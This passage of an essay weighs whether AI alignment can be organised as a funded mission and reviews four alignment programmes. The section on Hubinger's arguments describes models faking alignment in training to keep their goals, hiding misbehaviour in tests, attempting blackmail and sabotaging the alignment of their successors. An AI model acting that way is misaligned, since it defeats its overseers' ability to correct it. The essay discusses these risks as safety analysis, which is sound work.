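Mariana Mazzucato, the leading advocate of missions, relies mainly on case histories. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) she argued that public money had paid for much of the technology in an iPhone, including the internet, GPS and the touchscreen. *Mission Economy* makes a stronger claim about Apollo. Kantor and Whalley summarise it as the view that space research had unusually high returns because NASA coordinated it well and the race with the Soviet Union motivated scientists. Mazzucato also co-wrote a 2023 simulation study, led by Giovanni Dosi, in which missions raised growth more than the same money spent on subsidies and tax breaks. A simulation can show that an argument is internally consistent, but its results depend on its assumptions about firms and governments.

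The Swedish economists Magnus Henrekson, Christian Sandström and Mikael Stenkula edited a critical reply, *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2024). They argue that officials seldom know enough to pick the right technology, that companies lobby to capture the money, and that advocates ignore what else the money could have paid for. They also think missions are a poor way to tackle wicked problems. Their evidence is economic theory and case studies, including many failures. Sandström, for example, has written about Swedish public investments in biogas and ethanol that did not create lasting industries.

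Both sides choose cases that suit them, and the statistical studies give each some support. Kantor and Whalley's results count against Mazzucato's claim about Apollo and growth, while Gross and Sampat's are good evidence that a government programme can affect for decades where people invent and what they invent. Neither study shows whether a mission is the best way to reach a difficult goal.

The critics' objection that officials may not know which approach will work matters more for alignment than the argument over growth, because an alignment programme is not meant to boost manufacturing. The objection is serious where researchers have no technical core and an official has to guess. It was much weaker for Covid-19 vaccines, because the government could rely on clinical trials to show which ones worked.

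### The cost of changing a scientist's subject

A new programme also needs people, and most good researchers are already working on something else. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to get them to change topics. NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets money aside for a topic of its choice and requests applications. Myers examined about 20 million pairings of a scientist with one of these requests, using software to measure how closely the request resembled the scientist's earlier papers.

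Myers then compared how the same scientist responded to different requests. Scientists were more likely to apply when more money was available and when the topic was close to their own. The ratio between these two effects shows how much extra money it takes to attract a scientist to a more distant topic. Myers also had to allow for competition, because scientists expect more funding to attract more rivals. The estimate would still be wrong if NIH put the most money into topics that scientists already found attractive, but staff told Myers that they mainly used the requests to fill gaps in what they were funding.

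Getting scientists to change topic was expensive. Myers calculated in the abstract of an early draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), that moving a scientist by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small move. A scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys might next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys. Developing a way to track genetic changes in viruses would be about two standard deviations further off, though still within virology.

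If a fourfold increase in funding is an extra $1 million a year, each researcher starts with about $333,000 a year. On these figures, moving 1,000 researchers one standard deviation towards alignment would take roughly an extra $1 billion a year. Myers's estimate is for a small change, so the cost of longer moves is a guess. Each further standard deviation might take another $1 million a year per researcher, or funding might have to quadruple again each time.

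| Distance from present work | Extra funding per year for 1,000 researchers, adding $1 million each per step | The same, quadrupling funding at each step |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Two standard deviations | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Three standard deviations | $3 billion | $21 billion |

The gap between $3 billion and $21 billion is a good reason not to rely on the bottom row. A machine learning researcher who trains language models might need only a small change of topic to work on scalable oversight, while a virologist would need a very large one. Myers's scale is based on biomedical writing, so it can't be used to measure either change.

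Several differences suggest the real cost would be lower. Biologists may need new machines costing more than $100,000 each to change topics, whereas AI researchers can often keep using the same computers and models. A programme could also start with the researchers whose work is already closest to its topic, rather than with typical ones. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1 per cent of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile. Students who have not yet specialised should be cheaper to attract than established scientists.

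Industry pay, however, could raise the cost. The scientists in Myers's data mostly chose between NIH grants, but an AI researcher can choose a company that pays far more than a university. Matching those salaries might cost more than persuading researchers to change subject.

The extra $1 million pays for staff, equipment and experiments, so the funder gets more research as well as a change of direction. Myers found that the scientists who won these targeted grants were productive enough that their output might more than offset the added cost. They also tended to stay with the new subject, so a few years of generous funding could influence their work after the grant ends.

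Researchers also change topics for reasons other than money. Many American physicists left their own work for radar in the early 1940s because of the war, and some AI researchers may be worried enough about alignment to switch to it for much less than Myers's figure. A funder could test this cheaply by offering grants of different sizes and seeing who applies.

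## Whether alignment is one solvable problem: the arguments and the estimates of its size

Before a government can estimate what solving alignment would cost, it needs to know whether alignment can be solved. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*, the philosophers Friederich and Dung (2026) argue that people who talk about "solving the alignment problem" often assume that alignment is binary, a natural kind, mainly technical, realistically achievable and clearly measurable. Any of these assumptions may be false. Friederich and Dung also argue that this way of talking may push societies to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible. Their concern is how people picture alignment, whereas Martin and Halina compared AI with the actual Manhattan Project.

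In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence goes further, arguing that alignment has no clear definition, that nobody could guarantee it even if it had one, and that guaranteed alignment still wouldn't make society safe. Großmann allows that developers can meet narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions.

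### Is there a single problem to solve?

Alignment is hard to classify as either solved or unsolved. A model might follow its specification almost always when writing software but much less often when giving medical advice, and next year's model might do worse at both. The online essay *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* mocks the idea that a clever team could solve the problem for good by publishing a paper called "Alignment is All You Need". Both the AI and the human aims it should match keep changing.

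But people often set thresholds for things that vary by degree. The Human Genome Project set a limit on errors, which gave it a definite end point. A regulator could likewise approve a model for a particular job once it passed some standard, since someone has to decide whether to deploy it anyway. The difficulty is finding a standard that most people would accept, so this objection is mostly about measurement.

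Alignment looks more like the category "weed", which just means a plant that somebody doesn't want, than like a natural kind such as gold, which exists whether or not anyone cares about it. Großmann borrows the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of what an AI could be aligned with: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. These can conflict. If a woman tells an AI agent to book the cheapest flight to her sister's wedding, and that flight lands an hour after the ceremony, booking it would follow her instruction but not her intention. If she would love to fly business class but is deep in debt, her preferences and her interests conflict as well. Großmann also cites Jha and colleagues' finding that improving one kind of alignment can worsen another.

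Parts of alignment could be solved even if alignment is not a single problem. Cancer isn't one disease either, and doctors learned to cure testicular cancer without waiting for a cure for all the others. Some alignment failures may even share a cause, since training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a high score, and a method that dealt with this could help with several subproblems at once. For a mission programme, "find hidden aims in models" is a much better goal than "solve alignment", which is as loose as "cure cancer".

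It is harder to say whether the work is mainly technical. Dung argues in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that values strongly influence experimental alignment research and that the field manages this badly. One of Großmann's examples shows how values can enter work that looks like pure engineering. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues removed gender stereotypes from a language program's internal associations. They cut the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Most people would agree with both choices, but no measurement determined them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds the political complaint that a narrow technical focus helps AI companies avoid being held responsible for what their systems do in practice.

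The usual answer is to define alignment more narrowly. In the discussion under *Why Solving Alignment Is Likely a Category Mistake*, one reader defended a technical meaning that leaves out whom the AI should serve, but conceded that this meaning was "arguably useless". The reader conceded too much, because no bank wants a model that deletes customer records without approval and then lies about it. Research that prevented this would be valuable under almost any view of what AI should do. The narrow definition fails only where a specification has gaps, because filling them requires choosing between values.

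### What nobody can guarantee

Großmann's case that alignment is unachievable starts with a theorem. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues showed that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether running it will cause harm. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever finish. If a perfect harm detector existed, someone could take any harmless program and add an instruction to do something terrible as soon as it finishes. The new program would cause harm only if the original finished, so the detector could be used to determine whether the original ever finishes. Turing's proof rules this out, so the detector cannot exist.

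This rules out less than it seems to, because a developer needs only a program that people can check, not a method that works on every possible program. Engineers have proved that certain compilers and operating-system kernels meet their specifications, even though no method could do the same for every compiler. Großmann accepts that worst-case results do not rule out restricted systems.

Those engineers wrote their programs with proof in mind, however, and nobody builds large AI models that way. No known method can quickly check even simple properties of ordinary neural networks in every case. Defining "harm" mathematically is also much harder than specifying what a compiler should do. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed addressing these difficulties with a formal safety specification, a model of the world, and a program that proves the AI will meet the specification in that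 model. Großmann replies that the guarantee is only as good as the model of the world. This is a fair objection for any system that deals with people, but less so for one that controls a pump.

Perhaps nobody needs a guarantee of safety. People fly without proof that aircraft never crash. Großmann replies that very rare failures add up. A model that fails once in 10 million actions will fail 100 times a day if its copies take a billion actions a day. That may be tolerable if each failure ruins one spreadsheet, but not if a single failure can spread, for example because the model copies itself to other computers or because every copy makes the same mistake on the same day. Großmann is right that nobody can promise safety in all conditions, but this doesn't show that alignment is unsolvable in the sense that matters to most users. The lack of a guarantee is a serious problem for assurance in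 the few uses where one failure could be catastrophic.

### What would count as success

Friederich and Dung's remaining assumption is that people can make alignment measurable. Großmann warns against calling a system misaligned whenever it leads to harm, because researchers could then explain every disaster afterwards but predict none of them. For example, if an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, it would have been helpful and obedient by the standards of the time. A test based on consequences would still class that AI as misaligned if transformers later caused a catastrophe. Großmann recommends deciding in advance what counts as aligned, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time.

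A fixed target can go out of date if AI systems change the values that people judge them by, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". For example, if millions of people talk for years to assistants that speak as though they had rights, more people may come to believe that assistants do have rights, and a survey would then show that the assistants agree with public opinion.

Researchers have measures for narrower questions. They can train a model to have a secret aim, hand it to another team, and count how often that team finds the aim. This is as clear a measure as the genome project's error rate. But success on it doesn't show that the team would find an aim that arose by accident, so here too the answer depends on which part of alignment the programme has taken on.

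### Aligned models in a complicated society

Finally, Großmann thinks even well-aligned models could do great damage, because the damage may come from how they interact with each other and with institutions. In predictive policing, an older example, a program sends more officers to one district, the officers record more crime because they are there to see it, and the program uses those records to send even more officers. Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that this loop can grow out of control even if every record is accurate.

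AI also makes some harmless actions so easy that they cause trouble when many people take them. A citizen who asks an assistant to draft an objection to a new building is doing nothing wrong, but if 200,000 citizens do so in a week, the planning office can't read all the letters. No assistant has misbehaved, and none can see the total. The planning office could limit the number of letters or ask the developers for help, but these are changes to institutions, not to models. Großmann also describes experiments in which groups of AI agents behaved worse than the same models did alone, but acknowledges that none of the experiments proved the individual agents were aligned to begin with.

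This part of the argument is sound, and it is a good objection to any government that funds technical alignment and then considers the matter closed. Großmann's main recommendation is to spend money now on making institutions more resilient. But it isn't an objection to a research programme, because a result can be worth having without being enough. Vaccines, for example, were worth having even though they did not fix the American health system.

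### Does talk of a solution encourage haste?

A company that expects researchers to solve alignment by 2030 has less reason to slow down in 2027. The example of the Manhattan Project adds to the pressure not to slow down, since people admire the project partly for the risks its leaders took to save time.

But people also use the same language to argue for stopping. Großmann quotes MIRI, which says that the only reasonable response to the risk of extinction is to halt AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. This treats alignment as a single problem that is either solved or unsolved. Großmann worries instead that people who wait for a solution may put off other measures that would help today. Friederich and Dung say only that the framing may bias decisions, which seems right. Researchers could measure this effect by describing alignment to some people as a problem with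 a solution and to others as a continuing job like air safety, then asking both groups how fast development should go.

### Olah's scale of difficulty

Many people in the field now use a chart by Chris Olah of Anthropic to describe how difficult alignment might be. Its horizontal axis runs from easy to hard, with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. The curves above it show how likely different people think each level of difficulty is. Anthropic's curve is highest between steam engine and Apollo, with a smaller peak near impossible.

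Apollo stands for a very large job that money and organisation could finish, and P versus NP for a problem that needs an idea nobody has had. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. A sudoku, for example, can take an hour to solve, but its solution takes seconds to check. Most computer scientists believe this gap is unavoidable for some problems, but nobody has proved it.

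P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, although it seems a less secure symbol of extreme difficulty than when Olah chose it. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-produced proof of an algebraic version of the conjecture, which researchers had regarded since the 1970s as an easier problem to solve first. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he was 96 per cent confident that P and NP differ. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported that the next day he felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect one soon.

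These results are only partly good news for alignment. They show that AI can now have ideas that people lacked, but both proofs came in a form that software could check line by line, so a model could try many approaches and nobody had to trust it. There is no similar way to check a method that an AI proposes for aligning its successor. Unlike a proof, such a method may be fairly easy to think of and very hard to check.

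In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, described the alignment problem to some of them, and asked how it compared with other problems in AI. About 57 per cent of those asked called it harder or much harder, though they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on at the time. The answers are now three years old, and AI has since solved many of the "other problems" that respondents probably had in mind. The question also did not distinguish between a problem that is hard because it is large, like Apollo, and one that is hard because it is strange, like P versus NP.

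### Why alignment could still be as hard as Apollo

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thought the models of late 2025 were already fairly well aligned. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argued that this was weak evidence about the future, because developers had faced only the easy versions of the problem. He thought alignment would be no harder than building the steam engine if developers only ever had to train away bad behaviour they could see.

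One hard version is scalable oversight of a system smarter than its overseers. Hubinger thought that in 2025 people could still read what a model did and correct it, though they sometimes needed another model's help with long transcripts. That has started to change, at least in mathematics. The day after the two November proofs appeared, Aaronson, a leading expert on the subject, had understood only a little of them and relied on the checking software instead.

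The other hard version is making sure that a model behaves well for reasons that will still apply when nobody can check. In early 2024 Hubinger had listed three ways this could go catastrophically wrong:

- **The first stage of training, on text, produces a model with harmful aims of its own.** Hubinger gave this a 5 to 10 per cent chance, and by late 2025 had lowered it to 1 to 5 per cent, because such models had kept behaving like predictors of text.
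- **Later training favours a harmful character.** A model that has read most of the internet can imitate many characters, including villains, and training by score makes some of them more common. Hubinger gave this 10 to 15 per cent.
- **Training on long tasks in the real world creates a harmful agent.** Hubinger gave this 20 to 25 per cent.

Hubinger expected the harmful characters that models play to become harder to spot as models improve. A weak model plays a superintelligence badly, so training favours characters that resemble film robots. When these characters misbehave, they do it crudely, for example by attempting blackmail. A stronger model could play a much more convincing schemer. Some models had already tried to hide their misbehaviour in tests but weren't yet good at it.

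The argument that long tasks are dangerous has more steps. An AI that can run a company for a year would be worth a lot of money. Whoever trains one will reward it for gathering resources and influence, because that is how companies succeed. Enough of this training may produce an agent with lasting goals of its own. Such an agent has a reason to act aligned during training so that nobody changes its goals, and once it does, its training scores no longer correct it. Hubinger thought developers had barely begun this sort of training, so he was not reassured that the problem was missing from the record of failures.

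Hubinger did not combine the three risks into one estimate. If they were independent, and the last two estimates had stayed the same, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be between 29 and 39 per cent. The risks are probably related, because a developer who could detect one kind of hidden aim might also detect another, and that would lower the combined chance.

Readers criticised the argument from both sides. One optimist replied that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as bridge builders do. The optimist argued that an aligned model can help supervise the next, slightly smarter one, which can then supervise its own successor. The optimist also expected that the villainous characters a model might play wouldn't get much cleverer, because they come from human writing, which contains no real superintelligence to copy. The optimist even said that current spending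 was enough and that people outside Anthropic should find something else to do. Hubinger agreed that the current level of investment was working, but not that it would keep working.

Their main disagreement was about the chain of supervisors. Hubinger said that the gap between one model and the next was growing, because AI capabilities were improving exponentially, and that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to catch problems. Another critic answered that capability has no natural unit. The length of task that a model can complete has grown exponentially, but the same progress is nearly linear on an index of benchmark scores. The critic is right that neither graph can settle whether the gap is growing. It would be better to measure directly what share of the faults planted in a new model the previous model can find, and whether that share falls from one generation to the next.

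A pessimist objected to a different part of Hubinger's essay, the suggestion that Claude 3 Opus, if it could think its values through to the end, might arrive somewhere at least as good as a typical person would. The pessimist thought Opus had come "not more than one millionth" of the way, because a model that has learned to play a kind character may have quite different preferences underneath. Neither could point to an experiment that would settle the disagreement, so reasonable people can still hold views at either the easy or the hard end of Olah's scale.

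### When the first attempt has to succeed

Even an alignment problem at the steam engine level of difficulty could be fatal. Boilers exploded for most of two centuries, and engineers learned to make them safer partly by examining the wreckage. They could do this because each explosion killed only people nearby. If the first serious failure of a very capable AI left nobody able to correct it, the same amount of engineering might not be enough, because engineers could not learn from earlier failures.

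Optimists answer that no single model will suddenly become powerful enough to take over the world, since training one is slow and extremely expensive, so failures will be small enough to survive. Hubinger agreed that one new model was unlikely to take over the world directly, but it wouldn't have to. Developers will probably use each model to help design the next, and a model with bad aims could quietly sabotage that work and pass its aims on. Alignment then has to succeed the first time developers hand over the research and can no longer tell whether a model is sabotaging it.

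Risk also accumulates over a chain of handovers. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of producing an aligned successor, and errors can't be corrected later, the chance of getting through ten generations is about 60 per cent. The chance is much better if people can usually detect and reverse errors, so being able to notice failures may help more than a slightly better training method.

Mission programmes have sometimes got things right first time. The uranium bomb worked without a full test, and the first attempt to land people on the Moon succeeded after staged testing by NASA that included two crewed flights to lunar orbit in the preceding seven months. Conditions at the Moon did not depend on whether a flight was a rehearsal, but a model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in the two. The objection is therefore strongest against methods that judge a model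 only by its behaviour.

### Counting person-years

Some rough estimates published online in March 2026 are an attempt to quantify Olah's labels in person-years (one person working full time for a year). They put the work on alignment since 2001 at about 3,600 to 27,000 person-years. They put the work of making steam engines reasonably safe at 15,000 to 30,000 between 1700 and 1900, and rocketry, from the first theory to the end of Apollo, at 3.3 to 3.7 million.

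| Ratio of total effort | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety to alignment so far | 0.6 | 8.3 |
| Rocketry through Apollo to alignment so far | 122 | 1,028 |
| Rocketry through Apollo to steam engine safety | 110 | 247 |

On these figures, alignment may have had only an eighth as much work as steam engine safety, or it may already have had more. It has had less than 1 per cent of the work that went into reaching the Moon. If alignment has had 10,000 person-years of work, a middle figure, then steam engine safety took about twice as much and rocketry about 350 times as much.

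The inputs deserve little trust because language models produced them. Different versions of Claude and ChatGPT estimated the alignment total several times, and some of their ranges did not overlap. One estimate from Claude was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years, and one from ChatGPT was 12,000 to 26,000. The published range runs from the lowest estimate to the highest, with a little added for research on how neural networks learn.

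The steam figures are also inconsistent. They include 10,000 to 20,000 person-years for boiler inspectors, supposedly because 500 to 1,500 of them worked for 45 years, but that would be 22,500 to 67,500 person-years. The smaller figure makes sense only if there were far fewer inspectors for most of that time. Inspection also isn't research. Without the inspectors, steam safety took 5,000 to 10,000 person-years, which is well within the range for alignment so far. By this count, a large share of the work of making boilers safe was getting safety practices adopted.

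The Apollo figure is more believable, since about 400,000 people worked on the programme at its peak, and eight years at that level would be 3.2 million person-years. But it covers all of rocketry, while the steam figure covers only safety, so a fair comparison with Apollo would include the work of building AI as well as aligning it.

The person who collected the estimates guessed that alignment was 10 to 20 per cent finished. The whole job would then take between 18,000 person-years (3,600 divided by 0.2) and 270,000 (27,000 divided by 0.1). Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the work that went into rocketry through Apollo. But these totals depend on that guessed percentage, which is what Hubinger and the critics disagree about. If the hard versions of the problem have yet to appear, nobody knows what share of the work is finished.

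Effort also predicts progress only when many people can divide the work. Twenty centres could share the work of sequencing the human genome because each could take its own stretch. Researchers had put perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into P versus NP by early 2026, about the same as steam safety took if inspectors are left out. Another 100,000 mathematicians might not have helped, because few would have had anything useful to try. Some alignment work is easy to divide, such as testing many models or looking for many kinds of misbehaviour, which a thousand auditors could do in parallel. But finding out how to trust a system that nobody can check may depend on one idea, and extra staff would mostly hinder each other.

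AI workers make the count even less meaningful, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model. These could do millions of person-years of research in a short time if people could rely on the results. Hubinger strongly supports using models this way. The same essay warns that developers would first have to align the models doing the research, and that people who had never worked on the hard problems themselves would be poor judges of the results.

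## What organised alignment programmes have done so far

None of the main alignment programmes has reached its planned end. OpenAI closed one ten months into a four-year plan. The British government has finished the first round of grants in another and changed the goal of a third. The largest philanthropic programme began only in June 2026. These four programmes have not run long enough to show whether a mission would solve alignment. They are better evidence about who controls a programme's resources and how long a plan stays sensible while AI keeps improving.

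### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Of the four programmes, this one looked most like a small Apollo programme, because it had one goal, a deadline, and a promise of 20 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then.

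OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed building an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then using it and vast computing power to align stronger systems. Before relying on this AI researcher, the team would need a way to train it on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. The team would also automate the search for problems in the model's behaviour and internal activity, and would deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods caught the worst misalignments. The plan therefore covered most of the technical subproblems, from scalable oversight to auditing.

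OpenAI stated in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing machine learning and safety researchers that the team had solved it. Relying on outside judges was better than letting the company assess its own work, but OpenAI did not specify what evidence they should accept. The dispute between Hubinger and his critics suggests that the judges would have disagreed about whether the team had succeeded, whereas it was clear whether Apollo 11 had reached the Moon.

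The test never took place. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. In May 2024 Sutskever left and Leike resigned, and OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

Accounts of what went wrong differ. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the company's Superalignment team, who said it never received close to 20 per cent. They said the team got a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

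Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, described a change of approach. They thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to keep improving its safety work as its models became more powerful. They wanted rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop", which Kahn took to mean more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team's work into its wider research. This was consistent with the original announcement, in which OpenAI pledged the computing power to the problem, not to the team alone, and said it expected "many teams to contribute".

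The pledge was also hard to measure. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or perhaps 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of it in the fourth. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a later New Yorker investigation, the team received 1 to 2 per cent. If that is a share of the same total, OpenAI delivered at most a tenth of what the strictest reading required, but was still on schedule under the loosest reading when it closed the team. Under that loosest reading, nobody could have shown that OpenAI had broken its promise until the fourth year.

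Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members dismissed Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only person with enough standing to win arguments about computing power. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start, and both accounts could be true. The sources were anonymous, but they agreed that the team got far less than 20 per cent. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

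On this evidence, Superalignment failed for organisational reasons. Nobody showed that its technical plan was unworkable, though ten months was too short to show that it would work. General Groves could order factories for the bomb project before the physics was certain, whereas Leike had to ask executives for chips that the company also needed for its products. OpenAI also lost skilled people; Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including cofounder John Schulman. If Nelson is right that much know-how is hard to put into words, OpenAI could not have kept everything these researchers knew by keeping their papers.

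### The Alignment Project

The British government chose a looser design in 2025, when AISI launched the Alignment Project. It started with £15 million (about $20 million), according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. More partners then joined, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million when the first grants were announced. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. DIGIT reported that researchers could also use up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, which matters because many universities cannot afford to run large models.

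The partners include Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities, and several companies whose models the research is about. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI promised $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. Foray and colleagues' warning about established firms steering public research applies here. The project has some protection, since a government institute runs it and its advisory board includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. But Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, is also an adviser.

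The project has no deadline and no final test that outsiders could apply. UK government officials wrote at its launch that "solving alignment" would remove one of the largest barriers to the use of AI, but the project's own aim is to speed up research. A grant fund should be judged by whether its best few grants were worth the cost of all the others, and the work this one has funded is too recent to judge that way.

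The project is now less certain to continue. In March 2026 AISI expected to reopen applications that summer. By August it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI gave no reason on the project's website. The British government was still willing to fund AI safety, and in October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards in general. AISI could spend all of that money without holding a second round.

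### Safeguarded AI

Britain's other programme, Safeguarded AI, had a much more specific plan. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, has put £59 million into it. The programme began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. Its first director was David Dalrymple. Großmann criticised his proposal for AI with mathematical guarantees.

Dalrymple originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as power grids while meeting a mathematical safety specification. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI's output through only if the output came with evidence that it met the specification. ARIA hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers. One group of researchers would build the mathematical tools, another would train AI systems to use them,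 and a third would try the results in real industries.

ARIA dropped the second part first. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Paying a special team to give AI these skills seemed much less useful if ordinary models would soon have them anyway. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that the programme would probably choose no team. ARIA's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA stopped it and moved £18 million to the mathematical tools.

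ARIA later cancelled the next phase of the industrial projects as well and made cybersecurity the main application, partly for political reasons. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. *Safeguarded AI* adds that the programme had relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events had ruled this out. Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

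The Manhattan Project also dropped methods quickly, such as the centrifuge, but it kept the same goal. ARIA changed its goal as well. It had good reasons, and finishing an obsolete plan would have wasted £18 million. Still, two years of AI progress overturned a plan written by people who followed the subject closely, and the same could happen to a ten-year alignment mission.

The new target is easier for outsiders to check. AI agents now write software much faster than people can review it, so ARIA wants other AI agents to help prove that important programs meet their specifications. Software can check these proofs, as it did the two mathematical proofs of November 2026. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, whose subjects range from code used on millions of Android devices to software for containing AI agents. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a "red team" will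 then use AI tools to try to break into the products.

This work also starts from a technical core. An earlier American defence programme, HACMS, verified parts of the software on a crewed helicopter, and those parts withstood sustained attack. But the effort of writing proofs grew steeply with the size of the software. AI may change this. ARIA has less to show so far outside computing. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business, built mathematical models of supply chains, and is now testing its ideas with companies.

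However, the programme gained a clearer test by moving further from the centre of alignment. The imaginary bank with a 200,000-line payment system would benefit enormously from a proof that the code met its specification, and this would be real progress on scalable oversight, at least for software. But the proof would show nothing about the aims of the model that wrote the code, or how it would behave on its next task. Ammann lists as an open question whether people should assume that leading models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". The bank would also need to get the specification right. ARIA has funded research on how the people affected by a system could help decide what its specification should be, which is a question of values that no proof can answer.

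### Resolution

Resolution, the largest new philanthropic programme, also takes a mathematical approach, but it aims at alignment itself. The nonprofit was founded in June 2026, according to Pirate Wires (2026). A month later it announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder. Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, leads Resolution.

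Resolution is guaranteed $108 million, and another $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. It plans to bring leading theorists and experimenters together and give them AI models to speed up their reasoning, without training large models of its own. Resolution argues that AI can now make real progress on theory, and that theorists have more ways to check their answers than experimenters who just try to raise a score. The weak point is applying a theorem to a real model, which may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

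Resolution aims to speed up progress towards alignment that people can be confident in, "or to find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard". Almost any competent research would achieve one or the other, so outsiders would find it hard to say that Resolution had failed. This goal would be far too vague for a mission, but it fits the kind of open search that Sarewitz and Nelson recommend where the technical core is missing.

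There is no consensus on whether the search can succeed. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August debate between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky thought that neither current human institutions nor anything much like them could align superintelligence. Irving indicated that he disagreed a lot. A clear proof that some popular approach cannot work would be valuable to both of them, and Resolution is right to count it as a success. After six months, it is too early to expect either a solution or such a proof.

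### Money and people

Resolution's grant is large for this field but tiny compared with the famous missions. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The table compares these commitments with average yearly spending on other programmes. The figures are rough because they use dollars of different years, and one year's commitments may fund several years of work.

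| Programme or type of spending | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, 2025 | $400 billion |
| Apollo | $22 billion |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | $18 billion |
| Manhattan Project | $9 billion |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments, 2026 | More than $1 billion |
| Human Genome Project, in today's money | $0.5 billion |
| Safeguarded AI | $0.02 billion |

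Coefficient Giving alone is therefore committing more to AI safety in a year than the Human Genome Project spent in a typical year. But it supports many organisations with different aims, whereas the genome project put its money into one well-defined task. Besides Resolution, these organisations include Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be misaligned, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

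Alignment receives far less money than AI development. The four technology companies' capital spending in 2025 was more than a thousand times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since the companies also bought warehouses and ordinary servers, and they fund their own safety research. But even if only a tenth of the money went on developing AI, the ratio would be more than 100 to 1.

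More money would not help straight away without people to spend it on. Coefficient Giving reports having more promising projects than people to work on them, and its own shortage of staff is the main limit on its grants. It is trying to attract researchers from other subjects. For example, it gave the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. The institute will be a useful test of whether getting researchers to move into AI safety costs less than Myers found among biologists.

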